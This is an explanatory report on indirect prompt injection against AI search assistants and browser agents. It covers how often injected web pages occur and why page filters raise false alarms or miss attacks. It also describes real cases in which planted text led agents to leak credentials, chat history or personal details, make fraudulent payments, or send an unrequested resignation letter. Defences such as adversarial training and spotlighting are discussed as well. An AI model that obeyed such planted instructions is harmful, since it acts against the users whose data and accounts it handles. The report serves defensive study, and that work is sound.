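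The definition of a successful attack also varies between tests. In *BrowseSafe++*, Sonnet 5 took at least one step towards following the injected instruction on about 20% of the pages it had correctly flagged. In a separate experiment that counted an attack only if it achieved its whole goal, the original injections succeeded against the same model on 2% of tasks. In INFUSE, 12.6% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded according to the language model judge, and 19.6% according to automatic checks for evidence such as altered files.

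Even within one test, a low attack success rate can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in INFUSE, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as resistance, because the model's runs often hit a spending limit and stopped early, which gave many attacks less chance to work. An attack can also succeed when the model finishes the user's task. GPT-5 completed the task in 94% of attacked runs, but the judge found that 26% of the attacks had succeeded, often because the model carried out the injected instruction as well as the task.

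Some companies don't publish attack success rates that can be compared. For an earlier generation of models, VentureBeat found that Google reported Gemini 3's improvements over older models but no absolute attack success rates. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores but didn't separate them by type of agent or show how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts.

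## Rare attacks and false alarms on the open web

Half of the test pages in Perplexity's BrowseSafe-Bench contain an injection, compared with roughly one page in 100,000 on the open web, according to the best available count. As a result, more than 99% of a filter's flags on ordinary pages can be false alarms, even if its flags are nearly always right in a benchmark and it catches the same share of attacks in both settings.

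### Counting injected pages

The most detailed public count comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a trained detector on so many pages would have taken too much computing, so they searched for fixed phrases. They collected phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in alternative verbs and nouns, which brought the total to 3,963.

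The search found 27,860 matches. Many were on pages that only discuss prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches. They grouped those with the same wording and position, studied a sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches look like, and opened representative pages in a browser. They reviewed unresolved cases individually to decide whether the text served as an instruction to an AI system or only quoted or described one. The researchers automatically accepted matches in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page, because they saw no likely innocent reason for such phrases to be there.

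They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belong to only 285 hosts, about one host in 87,000, so a single large site can change the page count a lot. Site operators added about 81% of the injections. About 18% were in material that other people supply to a platform, such as job postings, and 2% were in comments and similar posts.

A phrase search misses injections that don't use its phrases. Khodayari and colleagues say theirs misses disguised, implicit and non-English injections, along with new kinds that nobody has described yet. It also couldn't detect injections inside images, on pages behind a login, or on sites that show them only to AI agents. They therefore call their count a lower bound. The missed attacks probably include the most careful ones, since attackers who want to avoid detection have good reason to avoid well-known wording.

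For a search assistant, though, the figure could also be too high. About 45% of the injections were in HTTP headers, which an assistant that reads only extracted page text would never receive. Injections were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, which probably supply a large share of search results. But attackers can try to raise their pages' search rankings. A filter's precision depends on the share of injected pages among those the assistant retrieves, which a crawl can't measure.

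### Pranks, protests, promotion and theft

To study the aims of the injections, the researchers added cases from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. The combined collection has 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. An injection can have several aims, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Pages | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
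| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 7,311 | Produce random or endless text |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 3,358 | Don't reuse this page or train on it |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | Switch to an unrelated task |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 1,257 | Praise a product or cite this page |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secrets or hidden instructions |

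Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but a site owner who feeds nonsense to a scraper (a program that copies pages in bulk) might call it self-defence. Scrapers were the main target overall, but promotion matters more for search assistants because it was the main aim of injections directed at AI search systems.

For a company that cares only about promotion, data theft and attempts to run destructive commands, at most 1,408 pages in the collection, or 12%, are relevant. If the same share applied to the crawl, there would be about one such page per million.

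Google also searched Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for well-known phrases, had Gemini judge whether the matching text fitted the rest of the page, and then had people review the results. Some site owners were joking, for example by telling assistants to change their tone. Others wanted to add useful context to AI summaries, promote a business or keep AI readers away. Google found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

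Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase may be from a small base.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on data from the company's own security services. It rates the severity of each injection by its author's intent. Playful and protective injections are rated low, attempts to influence a hiring decision or review medium, scams high, and destruction or large-scale data theft critical. Requests for irrelevant output were the largest group, at 28.6%, but attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% and attempts to get past AI content moderation 9.5%.

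This mix is much more hostile than the one Khodayari and colleagues found. A security company's telemetry may well over-represent dangerous sites, and the grades reflect how much harm an attack would do if it worked, not how likely it is to work. In one case, a scam advertisement contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working against a deployed ad-checking system.

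The security company Zscaler documented the clearest criminal cases, two campaigns in July (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In one, fake software documentation contained instructions for programming agents to buy a $3 licence with cryptocurrency. In the other, attackers impersonated a cryptocurrency service and tried to get AI systems to treat their site as the real one. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings, which can make a rare page a common search result.

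Zscaler tested 26 models in its own agent on the sites. Four made the fraudulent payment. Two others judged the impostor site legitimate, but only when they didn't have the genuine site for comparison. Mascellino doesn't explain how Zscaler found the campaigns, and two cases are too few to show how common such pages are. Forcepoint, another security company, published real-world cases in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

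Most text addressed to AI systems isn't an attack. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a scan of 217 million Common Crawl responses by Signals Corps, which sells security software for agents. The scan found 7,959 sites that sent headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. The company also read llms.txt files, where site owners can leave guidance for AI readers, from 113,457 sites and found two attempts. If a filter flagged every message to an AI agent, nearly all of its flags would be false alarms.

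### What rarity does to precision

Precision, the share of flagged pages that really are injected, depends on how common injected pages are. Suppose a filter checks N pages, and a share p of them are injected. The filter has a detection rate r and a false alarm rate f. It correctly flags rpN injected pages and wrongly flags f(1 − p)N harmless ones. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

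precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If 10 of one million pages contain hidden instructions, a filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 9 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless pages, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% leaves about 100 false flags, so roughly one flag in 12 is correct.

The table repeats the calculation with the prevalence that Khodayari and colleagues found, again with a detection rate of 90%.

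| Injected pages per million | False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 8.06 | 1% | 7.3 | 10,000 | 0.07% |
| 8.06 | 0.01% | 7.3 | 100 | 6.8% |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, even catching every attack would raise precision only from 0.07% to 0.08%.

BrowseSafe had a precision of 97.8% on its benchmark. If only eight pages in a million contained injections and its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, it would flag about 17,000 harmless pages for every seven injected ones, a precision of 0.04%. Its false alarm rate on the open web could be lower, because the benchmark deliberately includes harmless pages that resemble attacks. OpenAI's Operator monitor, with a 99% detection rate and a 0.3% false alarm rate, would have a precision of 0.24% at the same injection rate.

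A filter that catches 90% of attacks would need a false alarm rate of about seven in a million for half of its flags to be correct at this prevalence. Current benchmarks are far too small to confirm such a rate. BrowseSafe-Bench has 1,845 harmless test pages, so even if a filter flagged none of them, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate was below about 0.16%. Confirming a rate of seven in a million would take more than 400,000 harmless pages with no false alarms.

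A filter with low precision can still be useful if the software quietly drops each flagged page. At a 1% false alarm rate, the assistant loses one harmless page in 100. If it reads ten pages per answer and the errors are independent, it would lose at least one harmless page in about 10% of answers, and often another page would contain the same facts. But if the software shows a warning for each flagged page, users would see nearly 1,400 needless warnings for every justified one and would soon learn to dismiss them.

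Splitting pages into pieces makes a low false alarm rate harder to achieve. If a page has 20 pieces, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the rate per page is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The filter would wrongly flag nearly 20,000 pages in a million. To keep the page rate at 0.01%, it could wrongly flag only about one piece in 200,000. If the errors always fell on the same few pages, the page rate could be as low as 0.1%, but the filter would flag those pages repeatedly.

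### Harmless pages that look like attacks

False alarms probably cluster, because some kinds of harmless page look much more like attacks than others. Google's scan produced an "overwhelming number of false positive detections", many in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their matches in Common Crawl. Of the 999 hosts with a match, 714 had no confirmed injection.

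Unit 42's article is an example of a page that is hard to screen. It describes many real injections and includes a request near the top for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses. The request is meant to protect assistants, but it is also a third-party instruction to an AI system.

Manuals cause false alarms because they tell readers what to type. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a test in which a set of combined defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation about system commands. A filter that learned to associate imperatives with injections could also wrongly flag recipes, even though an instruction like "preheat the oven" is plainly addressed to a cook.

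Shire and Kim (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *PIDS-Bench*. They assembled 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system instructions and the behaviour of AI models. They selected 872 by topic from public collections and wrote the other 600 to be especially difficult. A second person relabelled a sample of 200 without knowing the first labels or the detectors' results, and agreed in 199 cases on whether the text was harmless.

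The table shows how four published detectors and a simple list of keywords and patterns performed.

| Detector | Attacks caught in the ordinary test | Harmless security prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and patterns | 3.5% | 22.9% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% |

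The keyword list caught almost none of the attacks but flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts, so security vocabulary alone can cause many false alarms.

Shire and Kim also trained three detectors. The best had an F1 score above 0.98 and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary test, but it flagged 31% of the security prompts from public collections. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, because about a third of all harmless security prompts scored 0.9 or higher in one training run. No threshold gave any of the three detectors both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 10% or less on the prompts from public collections.

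Shire and Kim trained on harmless look-alikes, as Perplexity did. This removed nearly all the false alarms on prompts they had written themselves, but many remained on prompts from public collections. Their look-alikes resembled their own prompts, and they didn't test whether examples closer to the public prompts would work better.

Legal texts can also cause many false alarms, as texts about security can. Two of the detectors the researchers trained flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts, taken from European Court of Human Rights cases, but at most 3% of medical, financial and programming texts. For one of the two, the rate on legal texts varied widely between training runs. A single false alarm rate for the whole web could therefore hide that a filter works well for health questions and badly for legal ones.

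These stress tests use selected text, so they don't estimate how often a filter would make mistakes on the web. Most of the texts are also short prompts rather than web pages. But a person who asks a search assistant how prompt injection works will get many pages with similar text, and the filter could remove the best sources on the subject.

Two other papers support the idea that detectors react to particular words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. One filter, Granite, flagged two of the prompts with one such word (1.77%) and 12 of those with three (10.62%). Two other filters flagged none, so the problem isn't inevitable, although a filter that rarely flags anything would also do well on this test.

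*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding a single word typical of attacks to harmless text raised refusal rates by 40–50%, while comparable ordinary words had no such effect. The finding applies to both separate filters and main models trained to resist attacks. A company that replaces its filter with a better-trained main model may therefore still get false alarms.

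### One threshold for reading, another for acting

A company has to weigh false alarms against missed attacks, and the balance depends on what the assistant is about to do. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, L the cost of letting an attack through, and q the probability that a page is injected, given its score. Flagging the page is worthwhile when the expected loss from letting it through is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

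qL > (1 − q)C, or q / (1 − q) > C / L

Suppose the assistant is only reading. Losing a harmless page does 1 unit of harm and a slanted answer does 20, so the company should flag a page once the odds that it is injected are better than 1 to 20. Before the filter examines the page, those odds are about 8 to a million. The filter should therefore flag only very suspicious pages, those with scores at least about 6,000 times as common among injected pages as among harmless ones.

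Now suppose the assistant is about to email the user's private documents to someone. A needless request for confirmation still does 1 unit of harm, but a successful attack does 10,000. By the same calculation, the assistant should ask even if the page's score is only 12 times as common among injected pages as among clean ones. These numbers are invented, but any company that considers a leaked document much worse than a slanted answer should likewise act on weaker evidence before risky actions, even if most of the flags are wrong.

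Strict checks are also easier to tolerate before actions because assistants act far less often than they read pages. Suppose an assistant reads 200 pages for every email it sends. A filter with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag two pages per email if it checked every page, but would cause only one needless confirmation per 100 emails if it checked just before sending.

An unexpected action by the assistant is evidence of an injection. For example, an injection is much more likely if the assistant reads a page about bin collections and then tries to email a stranger. If 1% of such unexpected actions follow from an injected page, about 48% of the alarms from a check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would be correct, compared with 0.07% for the same rates across the whole crawl.

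Perplexity's idea of applying stricter checks after a borderline page is close to this arrangement. OpenAI's tolerance of extra false alarms from Operator's monitor also fits, because Operator could act on the user's behalf. Neither company published separate thresholds for reading and acting in those accounts.

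## What page filters miss, and why

Lowering the threshold before a risky action helps only if the filter gives injected pages higher scores than most harmless ones. Some injected pages score no higher than a recipe or a bus timetable, so no workable threshold will catch them. More training data would help the filter catch some of these pages but not others.

### Attacks unlike the training examples

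A trained classifier gives high scores to text that resembles the attacks it learned from. A new kind of attack may have little in common with those examples, so its score is hard to predict. This is why BrowseSafe did worse when Zhang and colleagues left whole categories of attack out of its training data, and it may also help explain the weaker results on multilingual attacks.

A benchmark can hide the problem, because the testers choose the mixture of attacks. If a share u of the attacks is new to the filter, then

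overall detection rate = (1 − u) × rate on known attacks + u × rate on new attacks

Suppose a filter catches 95% of known attacks and 40% of new ones. It would catch about 92% of the attacks in a benchmark where 5% are new, but only 40% of those from an attacker who uses nothing but new ones, as a determined attacker has good reason to do.

Filters that match fixed patterns are the most vulnerable to rewording. David C advises developers to be wary of blocking known phrases, because an instruction can be reworded in endless ways. A trained classifier can cope with many rewordings, but attackers can learn from their failed attempts. In a 2025 study that David C links to, adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences they faced.

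Companies therefore try to find new attacks before criminals use them. Microsoft ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 people competed to get past a set of defences, and it released over 370,000 of their prompts for research. Anthropic uses both human researchers and an automated attacker to attack its browser agent, and says the humans are consistently better at finding creative attacks. That suggests a limit to synthetic training data like Google's. Software can produce many variants of a known attack, but someone usually has to find the attack first. A new attack may keep working until the company retrains the filter.

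### A filter that is weaker than the main model

A filter has to check every page quickly and cheaply, so companies often use a model much smaller than the main one. The main model may understand text that the filter can't. For example, a large main model can probably read a council page in Welsh well, while a small filter trained mostly on English may not. The main model can also work on a page over several steps, use tools and combine what it finds with other pages, while the filter usually reads each piece once.

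*Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes how outside researchers got xAI's assistant Grok to leak a user's name, approximate location and chat history through instructions that the initial safety checks could not read. By late August, xAI had not acted on the researchers' June report, and Google had made Gemini more resistant to a related attack but had not fully fixed the vulnerability.

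A filter's training also matters, not only its size. Perplexity's detector, with 0.8 billion parameters, did better on the company's test pages than a general model with 20 billion, because Perplexity had trained it for that one task. But a small filter can recognise familiar attacks very well and still fail on a page that takes more knowledge or more work to interpret. A filter as capable as the main model would miss fewer of these pages, but the company would have to pay for a large model to read every page twice.

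### What the theory rules out

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models this gap defeats every fast filter. They studied filters on users' prompts, but a page filter also screens text before the main model acts on it.

Their theorem starts from any source of varied, innocent prompts. It shows that there is a language model, and a method of producing harmful prompts for that model, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. In terms of error rates, every such filter has

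detection rate ≈ false alarm rate

on these prompts. A filter that flags 1% of the innocent prompts would catch about 1% of the harmful ones, so it would do no better than flagging prompts at random.

The proof assumes that the filter is much faster than the main model and has no access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), although its developers can try out prompts on the model while they train the filter. It also assumes that the filter lets most innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could reject everything. Finally, it assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. Cryptographers have proposed several, but the security of each rests on an unproved assumption.

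The assumption about speed fits current practice. Ball, Gluch and colleagues point out in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (ICLR version, 2026) that Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than they believe models such as GPT-5 have. They attribute this partly to the delay and cost that a very large filter would add.

But the theorem proves only that such a model exists, not that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is one. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that security researchers have dismissed artificial-looking flaws before. Their example is a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that control digital money) that attackers used to steal more than $60 million in 2016. In the later version, they add that an outside body may want to impose a filter on models it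 can't inspect. One counterexample is enough to rule out such a filter, because it would have to work for every model.

This is a good answer to a regulator who hopes to make any model safe by attaching a standard filter, but it matters less to a company that needs a filter for one model, which it can test and retrain.

The theorem concerns prompts that an attacker has deliberately made indistinguishable from innocent ones, so it also doesn't show that a particular filter fails on ordinary pages. Most of the injected text that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from a few dozen stock templates, and a small filter could catch all of it without contradicting the theorem. The theorem gives no miss rate for BrowseSafe, Prompt Shields or any other product. It also doesn't cover filters as slow as the main model, or detectors such as TaskTracker, which read the main model's internal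 activity. The 2025 version includes results for more powerful filters, but only for models that cooperate with the attacker.

Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers filters on replies, and it applies even if the filter is slower than the main model. These filters can miss harm that becomes clear only later, in the world. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. A wrong price in a search assistant's reply is a simpler example, because nothing in the text shows that the price is wrong.

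### The same sentence in two tasks

A filter that checks only the page can't take the user's request into account. Suppose the council's page includes the sentence "Email your name and address to the waste team to start a subscription." If the resident has asked the assistant to sign them up, sending that email is what they want, but if they asked only for the price, sending it would give away personal details without permission. In a forum comment, the same sentence might be a helpful tip or an attempt to collect addresses.

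A filter that scores each sentence alone gives the same sentence the same score every time. Suppose a sentence is harmless in 90 cases out of 100 and part of an attack in the other ten. Flagging it produces 90 false alarms, while allowing it lets all ten attacks through. Training on more pages can improve the filter's estimate of how often the sentence is part of an attack, but it can't help the filter tell which cases are attacks, because the text is the same in both.

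Giving the filter the user's request, as in TaskTracker's design, would help with some of these cases, but it may not be enough. If the resident wants to sign up and the forum comment gives an email address, the filter also needs to check whether the address belongs to the council.

### OpenAI's case against relying on classifiers

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) builds a broader argument on this lack of context. Early injections could be as simple as a direct command to AI agents added to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed. As models got better at ignoring such commands, attackers began adding plausible reasons to follow their instructions. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use to persuade people to hand over money or information.

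OpenAI describes an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a colleague's routine follow-up about a staff restructuring, but one of its tasks would have sent an employee's personal details to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research their emails about a related process. The request made the email relevant, so the assistant had a good reason to read it closely.

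Many security specialists recommend putting a classifier between the agent and the outside world to label each input as malicious or ordinary. OpenAI says such systems don't usually catch fully developed attacks. To judge the restructuring email, a classifier would have to work out whether the earlier conversation mentioned in it happened, whether the sender was authorized to ask for the details, and whether the outside address belonged to a genuine service. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context.

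OpenAI therefore wants developers to limit what an attacker can achieve by deceiving the assistant. It compares the assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to recognise dishonest customers but expects some to succeed, so a separate system limits how much the worker can pay out. OpenAI says most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knows of fail because the model refuses to cooperate. A separate check called Safe Url is meant for cases where the model is persuaded.

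An outside test of AI browsers fits this account. In June 2026 the security company LayerX described how a page that misled AI systems about their situation got six browsers and plug-ins to copy a user's login credentials and send them to an attacker. According to LayerX, as reported in Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026), OpenAI fixed the problem in its Atlas browser, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, and three smaller companies didn't reply. LayerX had reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, so the results may not describe the versions people were using by June. They also don't show whether a page filter examined the page in each product and missed the attack.

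The argument about missing context is convincing, but OpenAI gives no test results for its claim that classifiers usually fail, and it doesn't say which classifiers it means. In January 2025, it had reported that Operator's monitor caught 99% of test attacks just after an update to handle newly found ones.

There may also be a selection effect. Researchers have little reason to report an attack that a filter stopped, so the attacks that reach OpenAI's security team have often got past some defence. A filter could stop nearly all other attacks and still do badly on the reported ones.

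The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to social engineering, which the company had also made in December 2025, misleading. The two do differ, because a person who reads a fraudulent email knows that it isn't an instruction from their own mind, whereas a language model receives the email and the user's request in a single sequence of text. The comparison may therefore make the model's weakness seem too much like ordinary gullibility. It works better for the filter, which has to assess whether a stranger's message is honest.

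### How Anthropic's results fit with this

Anthropic's tests seem to contradict OpenAI's claim that classifiers usually miss serious attacks. When Anthropic improved the safeguards in Claude's browser extension, of which classifiers were a central part, the number of successful attacks fell by 80% to 86%. Such a large reduction would be hard to explain if OpenAI's claim were true.

The most likely explanation is that the two companies were describing different attacks. Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work, which a classifier's developers can prepare for. OpenAI was describing attacks that people had built around a believable story.

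An invented example shows how both companies could be right. Suppose that without a filter 100 attacks would succeed, of which 85 use known techniques and 15 are carefully written deceptions. If the filter stops 95% of the first group and 15% of the second, it stops about 81 known attacks and two deceptions. That matches the 83% reduction Anthropic measured for Opus 4.5, even though the filter misses 13 of the 15 deceptions. Against an attacker who used only deceptions, it would stop 15% of attacks. Neither company has published the real proportions.

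Attackers' persistence could also explain part of the disagreement. As Chen and colleagues found with Perplexity's detector, a filter that stops most first attempts may stop far fewer attackers who keep trying.

Results for a later Anthropic model show that a large reduction isn't guaranteed. VentureBeat reports a February 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a relative reduction of 27%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. A filter's usefulness evidently depends a great deal on the task and how many times the attacker tries, as well as on the filter itself.

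Better main models may also reduce the problem that OpenAI describes. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages with injected instructions, including ones that seem authoritative or urgent, and rewards it for refusing to follow them. Unlike a filter that sees only the page, the main model also sees the user's request. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest agent-safety improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resisting prompt injection. But Opus 5's perfect score in the browser test doesn't show how well classifiers handle deception, because an attack can fail even if the classifier misses it.

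A direct test would run the same filter on two sets of attacks, one based on known techniques and the other on deceptions written by skilled persuaders. Testers would need to collect the deceptions before any filter had checked them, to avoid the selection effect. They would also need honest messages that make similar requests, such as real emails from an HR department, because a filter could catch every deception by flagging all requests for employee data.

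The testers could then run the filter again with the user's request included. If it caught many more deceptions without raising more false alarms, lack of context would be the main problem, and companies could fix much of it by giving filters more information. If the detection rate barely changed, OpenAI's comparison with lie detection would look stronger. If the filter caught most deceptions from the page alone, OpenAI would be wrong about classifiers, or at least about that one. Neither company's account includes such a test.

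### Defences with and without a guarantee

Even a filter that did well in this test would sometimes miss an attack. Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed but may not stop every instance, and deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A deterministic defence works even if the system includes a language model whose output nobody can predict exactly. For example, an injected page can't make an assistant send an email if the assistant has no tool for sending one.

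Microsoft classes both Prompt Shields and Spotlighting as probabilistic. Spotlighting marks retrieved text so that the main model can distinguish it from the user's request. One version adds a special symbol between all the words of a document and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the document, but it still can.

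Microsoft's explanation of the term emphasises the randomness in how a language model chooses its words. But even a page filter that always gives the same page the same score offers no guarantee, because nobody can be sure how it will score a page it hasn't processed before.

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, but says that detecting indirect prompt injection with certainty is "still an open research challenge". Software can check with certainty whether a page contains a particular phrase or comes from a listed site, but nobody has found an equally exact test for whether a passage is an instruction the user wouldn't want the assistant to follow. Microsoft therefore tells developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine deterministic and non-deterministic defences.

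OpenAI takes a similar position. Fortune (2025) quotes its view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and The Decoder reports that the company calls deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI is still optimistic that it can greatly reduce the risk over time by finding attacks early and responding quickly. These views are compatible, since a company can keep lowering the attack success rate without being able to promise that it is zero.

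The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more doubtful that anyone can remove the underlying flaw. David C, its technical director for platforms research, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special access that an attacker tricks into misusing it. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but David C argues that they can't fully repair a language model. The model itself doesn't distinguish instructions from data, and filters, special training and markers around retrieved text only try to add that distinction.

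He considers this a strong possibility but doesn't claim to have proved it. His argument also applies to current language models, so a future design that separated instructions from data could change the answer. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

David C worries most that developers will repeat the history of SQL injection. Many websites came to depend on databases before their developers had dealt with the risk, and it took about a decade of break-ins and data leaks before safer defaults made successful attacks rare. Developers are now adding language models to other software in much the same way, but they have no equivalent fix to adopt. He concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. A company could reasonably accept that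 risk in an assistant that only looks up bin collection days, and refuse it in one that can also open the resident's email.

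## What limits the damage when a filter misses

Software companies try to remove errors from their programs and also add protections that make any remaining errors harder to exploit. Microsoft treats prompt injection the same way. It designs its assistants so that an injection shouldn't harm the customer's security even if it gets past Prompt Shields.

For an assistant with access to email, bank accounts or company software, *Building Browser Agents* (2025) considers even a very low failure rate unacceptable.

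Suppose the page filter misses the comment on the residents' forum, and the comment contains an instruction to send the user's name, which the assistant knows from an earlier chat, to an outside website. The main model may still ignore the instruction. If it doesn't, the software around it may block the website, ask the user before opening it, or have no way to contact it.

### Training the main model to ignore injections

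Like Anthropic, Google trains its main model on simulated injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind prepared Gemini 2.5 for such attacks.

The team wrote a wide range of conversations in which the model used tools such as email, with invented private data in the context. Automated attackers then produced thousands of injections that got the model to send this data out. To get examples of the right behaviour for each successful attack, the team ran the model again with an added warning and kept the responses that resisted. A separate model, which was not given the retrieved text, then compared each response with the user's request, and the team discarded any response that still followed the injection. The team trained Gemini on the remaining examples and also used reinforcement learning, in which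 a model learns from rewards.

The researchers included the email tool in training but left out the calendar tool, to test whether the training carried over to unfamiliar tools. They then ran three automated attackers that adapted to each model. Two of them, TAP and Actor Critic, write injections in ordinary language. The third, Beam Search, searches for effective strings of random tokens.

| Tool | Attacker | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
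|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in the training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points. Results varied widely between attackers. Gemini 2.5 resisted nearly all the random strings, but the best ordinary-language attacker still succeeded almost every time with the unfamiliar tool. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly explains that success, because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

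The new model looked much more resistant to old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections designed to work against Gemini 2.0, the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The team writes that it would have overestimated the new model's resistance if it had tested only these attacks. The training didn't noticeably harm Gemini's performance on ordinary tasks, a common worry about this method.

OpenAI also uses an automated attacker to protect the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to improve the injection, and repeats this several times before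 settling on a final version. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do.

In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it, and by December 2025 it had released a version trained this way to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. OpenAI's account shows that it can find and respond to new attacks, but it doesn't show how much safer the agent became, because it gives no success rates from before and after the update.

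### Marking the text that strangers wrote

Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking retrieved text, changes the model's input without retraining the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested three modes of it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The success rates below are for GPT-3.5 Turbo summarising documents.

| Mode | Change to the page | Attack success | Main drawback |
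|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% to 60% | No protection |
| Delimiting | A marker before and after the text | About half as high | An attacker who learns the marker can imitate it |
| Datamarking | A symbol throughout, as in "Garden^waste^costs^£52" | 3.1% | Less suitable for some material, such as computer code |
| Encoding | The whole text in a code such as Base64 | 0.0% | Weaker models misread the text |

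Encoding had the best score, but GPT-3.5 Turbo also became much worse at ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, so some of the protection may have come from the model's difficulty in reading the document. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest, since datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four standard language tests. They advise against delimiting. Base64 encoding also makes each page about a third longer, because it turns every three characters into four, which gives search assistants another reason to prefer datamarking.

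The researchers suggest choosing a new marker at random for every request, so that an attacker who discovers one can't use it again. If the software picks k symbols from a set of N, the chance of guessing the marker is

1 / Nᵏ

If the marker is five random symbols from a set of 30, an attacker has about a one in 24 million chance of guessing it. Microsoft now describes a randomised marker for the delimiting mode too.

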